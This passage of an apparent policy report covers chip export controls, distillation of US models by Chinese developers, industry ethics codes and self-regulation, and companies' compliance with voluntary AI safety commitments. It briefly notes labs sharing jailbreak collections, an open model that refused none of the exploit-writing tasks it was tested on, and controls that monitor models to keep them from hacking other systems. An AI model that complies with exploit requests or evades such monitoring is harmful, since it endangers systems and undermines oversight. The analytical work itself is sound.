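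The evidence is weaker for the flagship models that determine the measured gap. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model, which it credits to changes in the model's design.

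American companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents K3's poor hacking results as support for the accusations, but training with less compute could by itself make a model weak at hacking.

The best evidence that distillation mattered comes from people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot. They told Reuters that American safeguards against it had slowed both companies, and that Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta. If distillation had contributed little, losing access to Claude and GPT would not have caused delays. The sources are anonymous, but their account runs against the companies' interests.

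Distillation can't close the gap completely, because the stronger model has to exist first. According to NDTV, it also can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Smuggled and rented chips narrow the gap too, by reducing *k* itself. The measurements therefore show how Chinese developers performed under controls that could be partly evaded, and tighter controls might have produced a longer lag.

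### Where the shortage shows

A company can train a good model and still lack the chips to serve its customers. After releasing R1, DeepSeek had to restrict access for software developers, presumably because it had too little compute to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested in 2025 that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI in China. Media outlets reported that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were idle, but many of those chips were in data centres too unreliable to serve AI models at scale, so DeepSeek could not simply have used them.

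Lost experiments are harder to see because companies seldom publish their failures, but DeepSeek's R2 is an exception. R2 was expected in May 2025, but a failed attempt to train it on Huawei chips delayed it, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. Visits to DeepSeek's chatbot site fell by nearly 40 percent between February and July. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's technology, so American controls were only part of the cause of the delay.

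Chinese and American developers differ far more in revenue than in capability. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it had doubled every year since 2022. Another doubling would bring it to $210 million. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, about 300 times as much. Export controls explain only part of this gap. Chinese developers charge less and often give their models away, and Mynavi News reports that data and compliance rules prevent some foreign companies from using Chinese models. But a company that earns little now will find it harder to afford a larger training run later.

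Moonshot's dependence on foreign data centres is the clearest sign that limited access to chips slows Chinese model development. The company has released a major model every six months. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expected this interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it lost all its overseas computing, and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

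### Whether the controls work

Critics say the controls have failed because Chinese models keep pace, while supporters reply that the gap would be smaller without the controls. The size of the gap alone can't show which side is right.

Developers' behaviour when they lose compute is better evidence, and it favours the supporters. Chinese companies pay for smuggled chips and sign long rental contracts abroad, which they would not do if extra compute were of little use. DeepSeek's founder named chips, not money, as his constraint. The controls have therefore probably made Chinese models weaker than they would have been, but the size of the effect is much less certain. If the controls raised *k* from three to 10, the formula implies that they added about five months. However, Chinese developers earn so much less that they would probably have trained on less compute even in a free market, and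 nobody knows what *k* would have been in that case.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad offers a better test, because it affects some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall further behind than the others in 2027, less computing power is a likely cause.

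Tighter safeguards against distillation complicate this test because they arrived at about the same time as the new rule. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November and had already fallen behind schedule, partly because of those safeguards, so the new rule can't explain the whole delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards and the loss of compute might affect different stages of training. The safeguards mainly affect post-training, which refines a finished model for particular tasks, and so would slow intermediate releases. A loss of compute would mainly affect pretraining, the large initial run behind each flagship model. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but he thinks the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable over time.

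### Whether the controls slow AI worldwide

Export controls could slow China without slowing the frontier, because American companies lead it. When chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China can go to an American developer. Suppose American developers would otherwise have received 85 of every 100 chips and Chinese developers 15. If a ban sends all 100 to the Americans, their compute rises by 18 percent and the world's total stays the same. With the values used above, that would bring American progress forward by about three weeks.

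BIS evidently thinks that Chinese and American buyers compete for chips, since its H200 rule forbids sales to China that would delay American orders. If chips were plentiful, Nvidia would respond to losing Chinese sales by making fewer chips, which would reduce the world's compute but leave American developers with as much as before.

The first weeks of the November rule showed that chips don't always move so easily. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Southeast Asia had excess computing capacity after the rule shut out Chinese customers. The chips were already installed, and an American developer may not want to use them there. Nvidia can redirect chips it has not yet delivered. The Business Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four countries in the region.

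Controls on chipmaking tools could have a larger effect on the worldwide pace of AI development, because they stop factories from adding to the supply of chips. With better tools, SMIC might have become a major source of AI chips. But AI Frontiers argues that Western chipmakers would then have invested less, for fear that SMIC would drive down their profits, so the net loss of chips is uncertain. Controls might also slow frontier development if they left Chinese developers with fewer new methods to publish, since American developers can use those methods.

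Critics also claim that the controls intensify a race. Some argue that they taught Beijing how much AI chips matter. AI Frontiers suggests that state-owned companies may have bought chips they didn't need because the controls signalled that chips were important, but calls the evidence weak. The timing doesn't support this argument either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip rules, and its success would have set off heavy spending in both countries anyway.

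The controls could also ease the pressure by keeping China further behind. Axios reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until Kimi K3 unsettled them. A longer lead gives American developers more time to be careful, but the controls don't require caution, and developers may use the extra time to build stronger models.

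A longer lag gives defenders more time to prepare, whatever the developers decide. AISI describes the gap as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are released, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards.

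## Ethics principles, ethics boards and industry codes

Export controls limit what AI developers can buy, while ethics principles are supposed to influence what they choose to do. Since about 2016, most large AI companies have published statements of values. Some have appointed ethics boards, and several have joined industry bodies that write shared codes. No law requires these measures, and the penalties for ignoring them are usually weak or missing.

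An ethics statement could still change conduct. Engineers might make different decisions after reading it, employees, journalists or customers might cite it against the company, or companies might adopt a common code and press one another to follow it. Much of the best evidence on these effects comes from outside AI, because other industries tried such codes decades earlier.

### Whether a code persuades engineers

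The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing professionals, has had a code of ethics since 1972. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects what developers say they would do. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

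Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told 78 of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the other 90 only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions on a developers' forum, and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

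The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleaner whenever their software detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds, because the groups were small. By a rough calculation, the code would have had to shift the professionals' answers to a dilemma by about 27 percentage points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The study would probably have missed a code that changed the mind of one developer in 10. The control group had also just read that its employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM's text with a general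 appeal rather than with no mention of ethics. It also measured intentions rather than actions.

Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. Several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code in front of them. Others, including the 1998 study of business students that McNamara and his colleagues adapted, found no effect. Reading a code once seems unlikely to have a large effect, but it could have a small one.

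News stories may be more persuasive. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case said they would write the cheating software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. However, the comparison was not randomised, and students who follow such news may simply care more about ethics.

Even an engineer who thinks a product is unethical may not be able to change what the company does. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen engineers raised objections with their managers about the software that cheated emissions tests but didn't go to the authorities, and the company sold the cars.

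### Google's weapons pledge

Google is the best-known test of whether published principles expose a company to effective criticism. In 2018 its employees learned that it was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Several thousand signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In early June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Within a week its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

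Google gave up Maven before it had published any principles, so the employees' pressure produced both the decision and the principles. The principles may have had an effect of their own in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. But it also said that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract, so it might not have won anyway.

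In March 2019 Google appointed an external ethics council of eight members, who were to meet four times that year and could only advise. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. A different member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

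An advisory board can sometimes influence a company more by resigning than by giving advice. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced in June 2022 that it would develop a drone armed with one, shortly after its ethics board had voted against a more limited trial. Nine board members resigned publicly, and the embarrassment led Axon to pause the project, at least for a time.

Google's employees had less success later. In 2024 the company fired dozens of people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. That year nearly 200 workers at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, cited the AI principles in a letter asking the company to end military contracts, but it did not end them. In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies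 and governments should work together to support national security.

Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. Critics could cite it, but Google didn't need anyone else's consent to delete it. The company seems to have feared its staff less in 2025 than in 2018, and to have wanted government business more.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call this "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing. In their view, companies publish principles to look responsible and to persuade legislators that new laws are unnecessary. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in 2019 about the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He had helped draft "red lines" to prohibit uses of AI such as autonomous lethal weapons. He wrote that the group, which had many members from industry, removed the phrase "red lines" from its guidelines.

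Defenders reply that principles are a step towards law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for AI in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed a version of them weeks later. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a definition of an AI system close to the OECD's, and its preamble cites the guidelines that Metzinger complained about. The Act also partly restores the red lines, as law, by banning several uses of AI outright.

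This is a good defence of principles that governments and public bodies negotiate. It is a much weaker defence of a company's own principles, since legislators didn't need Google's list to write the AI Act. It also doesn't show whether principles sped up or delayed legislation, because nobody can observe how quickly Europe would have acted without them.

### Responsible Care

A code might work better if an entire industry adopted it, because rivals would have a reason to watch one another. The American chemical industry tried this after 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The public blamed the industry as a whole, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government already distrust.

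The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989. All members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published the main study of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

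King and Lenox used emissions reports that American factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. These facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant would normally emit for its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

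Responsible Care members were dirtier than non-members to begin with, and they did not improve faster afterwards. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the gap was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they warned against concluding that the code did harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and its progress sped up after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the code, so non-members accounted for the acceleration. A company that quoted only its own falling emissions could have credited the code with a change that happened without it.

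According to the theory behind the study, a code without sanctions should appeal to poor performers. Outsiders find it hard to tell a careful company from a careless one. If both can claim membership, the careless one gains more, because it faces a greater risk of accidents and lawsuits and can cite the code in its defence. Economists call this adverse selection. After joining, a company can also adopt the paperwork and skip the expensive work, which economists call moral hazard.

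The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than the evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement. Responsible Care was a condition of belonging to an existing trade association, so most of the dirty members in 1990 hadn't joined to gain the credential. King and Lenox found no sign that later entrants were especially dirty or that clean companies left. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more accurately.

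The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, described the programme more favourably. It cited an analysis that attributes the programme's success to peer pressure, with executives of leading firms putting pressure on firms that lagged behind at industry meetings. Executives may well have applied this pressure, but the emissions data do not show that it worked.

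By 2002 the industry had replaced its original codes and required third-party verification of a new security programme, according to an industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme, according to a federal report he cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

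### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear utilities set up a much stricter industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within nine months of the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO has no legal authority over its members, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) notes. That authority belongs to a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

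The oil spill commission described how INPO worked in 2010. About 20 people inspected each site every two years, a third of them employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up its findings. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from one (the best) to five. An executive whose plant got a four had to explain it on the spot, and a five meant a shutdown.

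The industry's mutual insurer also charged higher premiums for plants with poor grades from INPO, and would probably have stopped insuring a utility that left the organization.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure failed for more than two years and became effective once the regulator, the NRC, had closed the plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the owner didn't fix the problems. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

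Former INPO president James Ellis attributes the organisation's success to the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, industry support, accountability and independence. King and Lenox put more weight on the NRC's power to punish, and also point to the industry's small size and to regulation that had reduced competition. The Peach Bottom case fits their explanation better, although INPO's inspectors also strengthened the NRC.

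INPO's effect is hard to measure because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, as there were with Responsible Care. Emergency shutdowns fell considerably over INPO's first three decades, but the NRC had also changed its own inspections.

The arrangement also has drawbacks for the public. INPO keeps its reports confidential, arguing that publicity would make utilities defensive. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC didn't issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. A regulator may also do less because the industry polices itself. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's robust safety culture. Unlike the companies that built INPO, the start-ups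 in a federal programme for new reactors have not lived through an accident, and only one of the programme's nine companies had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers.

### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's bodies look more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, than like INPO, which inspects US nuclear plants. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and universities, media organisations and advocacy groups have since joined. The partnership has published guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing large models, and launched a public database of AI incidents. Members don't have to follow the guidance, and the partnership doesn't inspect their systems. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change member companies'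 attitudes.

The Frontier Model Forum is a narrower group, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to work on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must show that it can build frontier models, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute. But the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes no inspections, grades or fines, and no procedure for expelling a member whose record gets worse.

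| Body | Who checks members | What a poor performer can face |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Inspection teams that include rivals' staff | Low grades in front of peers, higher premiums, a report to the regulator |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members themselves | Expulsion, never used |
| Partnership on AI | Nobody | No published penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | The forum when a company applies to join; no published checks afterwards | No published penalty |

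The forum's board has one employee from each of the six companies, mostly heads of policy, whereas INPO's board consists mainly of chief executives, who can order changes at their own plants. The forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, while INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010 and about 400 staff to cover 66 sites. The forum is too small to inspect the six companies, even if they wanted it to.

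It has still produced some useful work, including published technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities and how to use outside assessors. A related fund, which it now manages, gave $4 million to 12 research projects in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant paid for a test that developers and regulators can both use to check whether AI models can help with practical virology.

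In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 they had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to the forum's *Progress Update*. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models through distillation.

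All of this serves the members' own interests, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's and every developer wants to stop copying. King and Lenox's theory predicts that companies will share such information without sanctions. Safeguards that cost a company money or delay a release while its rivals go ahead are a harder case, and the forum has no means of enforcing them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes a related distinction, describing information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools with different purposes.

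An INPO for AI would face obstacles that the nuclear utilities did not. AI developers compete for the same customers, which utilities seldom do, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. The oil spill commission expected the same problem in offshore drilling, as well as worries about antitrust law. Membership is also incomplete, because no one from xAI or any Chinese developer sits on the forum's board. As with the utilities in 1979, an accident at one AI developer could bring strict regulation on all of them. But the utilities agreed to inspections by their peers after the accident at Three Mile Island, and they had a regulator that could shut their plants.

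## Whether companies keep the commitments they make to governments

Frontier developers have made three main sets of promises to governments: at the White House in July 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. These are harder to withdraw than a company's own principles, such as the list of forbidden AI applications that Google deleted from its website. Governments attached no penalties to any of the promises, and outside researchers have done most of the checking.

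### What the companies promised

The 2023 White House text contains eight commitments. Companies promised to red-team their models and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments concern public trust. Companies would develop watermarks or other labels for AI-made audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study AI's risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Seven companies signed first, eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

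The July text covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, it exempted every new model from a developer that stayed slightly behind the leader. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Anyone can check whether a Seoul signatory published its safety framework by the February 2025 deadline. The promise to stop if a model's risks become intolerable is more important but much harder to check, because an outsider would need a clear threshold and the company's full test results, both of which the company controls.

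The Accord of September 2026 is a single page that describes four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
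- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul texts. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines.

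| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, 20 by December 2025 | 6 |
| Easiest promise to check | Reports on major new models | A published safety framework | Hiring an external auditor |
| Deadline in the text | None | February 2025, for the framework | None |
| Appointed checker | None | None | An auditor for each company |
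| Penalty | None | None | None |

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The most detailed evidence on the 2023 commitments comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence published by the end of 2024.

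The seventh commitment, for example, says that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. The White House did not define "empowering". Wang and colleagues passed a company if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. They read each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search service to find more. Two of the four researchers then scored each company separately, giving a source and a quotation, and all four discussed any disagreement.

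Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot developer, passed this indicator. Their documents described safety reviews before each launch and teams with the authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed it but had the highest total, with 25 of 30, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple came last with 13. The average was 53 percent.

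The Wang and colleagues preprint, whose overall average is one point lower, breaks the scores down by commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other labels | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
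| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The score for watermarks is misleading. Eight of the 16 companies received full marks because they made no models that generate audio or images and so had nothing to label. Without those 32 automatic points, the published average would fall to about 50 percent.

On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one. Some of the zeros are less worrying because several signatories hardly develop models of their own, and Meta, which also scored zero, was giving away the weights of its flagship model. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail. But each indicator was met by at least one company, so a company can disclose something about its security without revealing enough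 to help thieves.

Companies did best on disclosures that also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. None met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other companies. Forum membership itself usually earned a company one of the 30 points, but this explains at most about three percentage points of the gap. The forum's members are also the richest developers, with the most safety staff and the most models to report on, so their higher scores don't show that the forum changed their conduct.

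### What the scores leave out

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Adobe, for example, tests its Firefly image model internally but got no point for internal red-teaming because its documents didn't make clear which risks the tests covered. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep several of the others in private and score zero on them.

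The method can also score companies too generously, because it treats a company's description of its conduct as evidence of that conduct. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and news reports. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, although a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Inflection got its point for an empowered safety team even though Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which may have included much of that team.

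Vague promises also make the scores depend on judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two scorers agreed on 76 percent of the 480 judgements. Since about half of the final scores were passes, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' initial agreement rate was therefore roughly midway between chance and complete agreement.

Assessors have disagreed about whether OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, meets the company's commitment. A year after the pledge, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the programme broke the commitment because it excluded problems with OpenAI's models, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment. OpenAI may have changed the programme between the two assessments,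 or the assessments may have applied different standards. Stein-Perlman also thought the wording was loose enough that a bounty excluding many model problems could arguably comply.

OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it promised the White House that it would have one. The study doesn't separate practices that companies already had from new ones. To estimate the effect of the promises, researchers would need to score the same companies before they signed, and also score similar companies that never signed. King and Lenox used mandatory emissions reports to make this kind of comparison for chemical plants, but AI companies didn't have to file equivalent reports in 2023.

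Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did to meet it and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. Companies would still be judging themselves, but critics would have specific claims to check. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

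Ten of the original Seoul signatories published a safety framework around the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The six missing from METR's count were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. Most of these six were far from the frontier, so their lack of a framework matters less. Zhipu is the important exception because its models later came within about six months of the best American ones.

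xAI met the deadline only with a draft. The draft applied to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the final framework in August 2025, a month after releasing its Grok 4 model.

A published framework can still require very little. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated the twelve frameworks available in late 2025 on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another. Most frameworks gave no numerical limit for acceptable risk and did not say what capabilities would make the company pause development.

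Those two omissions weaken the Seoul promise to stop, since a company whose framework contains no measurable threshold can't be shown to have crossed one. But the low percentages also reflect SaferAI's demanding standard, and a company could score badly on it while meeting the looser Seoul text.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades companies on their overall safety practices, including their frameworks. The highest overall grade in both its 2025 indexes was a C+. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so its standards are probably tougher than those of the governments that negotiated the commitments. But its ranking broadly matches SaferAI's, since both put Anthropic and OpenAI near the top.

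### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest dispute over whether a company broke a commitment concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, described it as its most intelligent model yet, and within a week let anyone use it for free. It did not publish a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until 16 April. Outside experts complained that this first version was sparse, and Google added more detail later that month.

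In 2023 Google promised to publish reports for all significant new public releases covered by the commitments. When critics objected that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, Google replied that the model was still an "experimental" release. A Google executive said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the model card when it made the model generally available.

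In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The commitments call for public transparency about how companies assess risks and whether outsiders such as governments take part. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

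Google's "experimental" label is a weak defence, because a model that anyone can use poses the same risks whatever its maker calls it. A safety report is most useful on the day of release, when customers and researchers start deciding how far to trust the model. Google's three-week delay therefore defeated the main purpose of its promise, though it may not have broken the wording, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for the report.

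### Promises as drafts of laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that they are faster and more flexible than legislation. The White House announced its 2023 commitments eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the European Union took more than three years to finalize the AI Act after it was proposed. Several people told Transformer that the commitments also let policymakers see how possible rules work in practice. Companies can try different ways of meeting a promise, and the same promise can apply in many countries with different legal systems.

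The prototype argument has some good evidence behind it, because several promises later became legal duties:

- **Safety frameworks.** A California law of September 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish one and follow it.
- **Reports on new models.** The same law requires a report no later than the model's deployment, which supplies the date missing from Google's promise.
- **Labels for AI-made content.** Another California law requires large providers to offer a free tool that shows whether their system made an image, video or recording. In 2023 the companies had promised to develop such tools.
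- **Outside checks.** Crowell & Moring report that Illinois has required safety audits and that California created a process for validating AI auditors in the autumn of 2026.

According to the first California law, major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but their reporting was uneven. The weak compliance of some companies became an argument for the law. Because legislators were requiring a document that companies already produced, it was harder for the industry to claim that the duty was impossible.

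Voluntary commitments don't always lead to lasting rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary commitments remained in place after that, though the federal government had no general power to enforce them.

Promises to governments can also delay legislation, as critics say companies' ethics principles do. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, includes many of the Accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. The Accord says only that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time". A company that opposes the bill could cite the Accord as evidence that Congress doesn't need to act, while a supporter could ask why the signatories would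 object to a law that requires what they have already promised.

Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that outside assessments would eventually need "teeth". The later record supports him. Companies mostly delivered documents that required little of them, and the low scores for weight security and red-teaming show how little outsiders can verify about the more demanding promises.

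### What the Accord's signatories have done since September

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

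The Accord gained its first dates on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to, according to the White House:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
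| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. Four weeks is a short time to hire an outside auditor, and a company that fails to name one in January will be expected to explain why. The other steps are easier to satisfy nominally, since many developers already had internal teams and each company can write minimum standards that it already meets. The board committee has only a target date.

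Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the company's board committee, so the public may learn that an audit took place without learning its result. Researchers who tried to score the Accord as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments would then have the same problem, because they could count the auditors but would have to rely on the companies' own claims about whether the controls work.

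## Company safety policies and voluntary pauses

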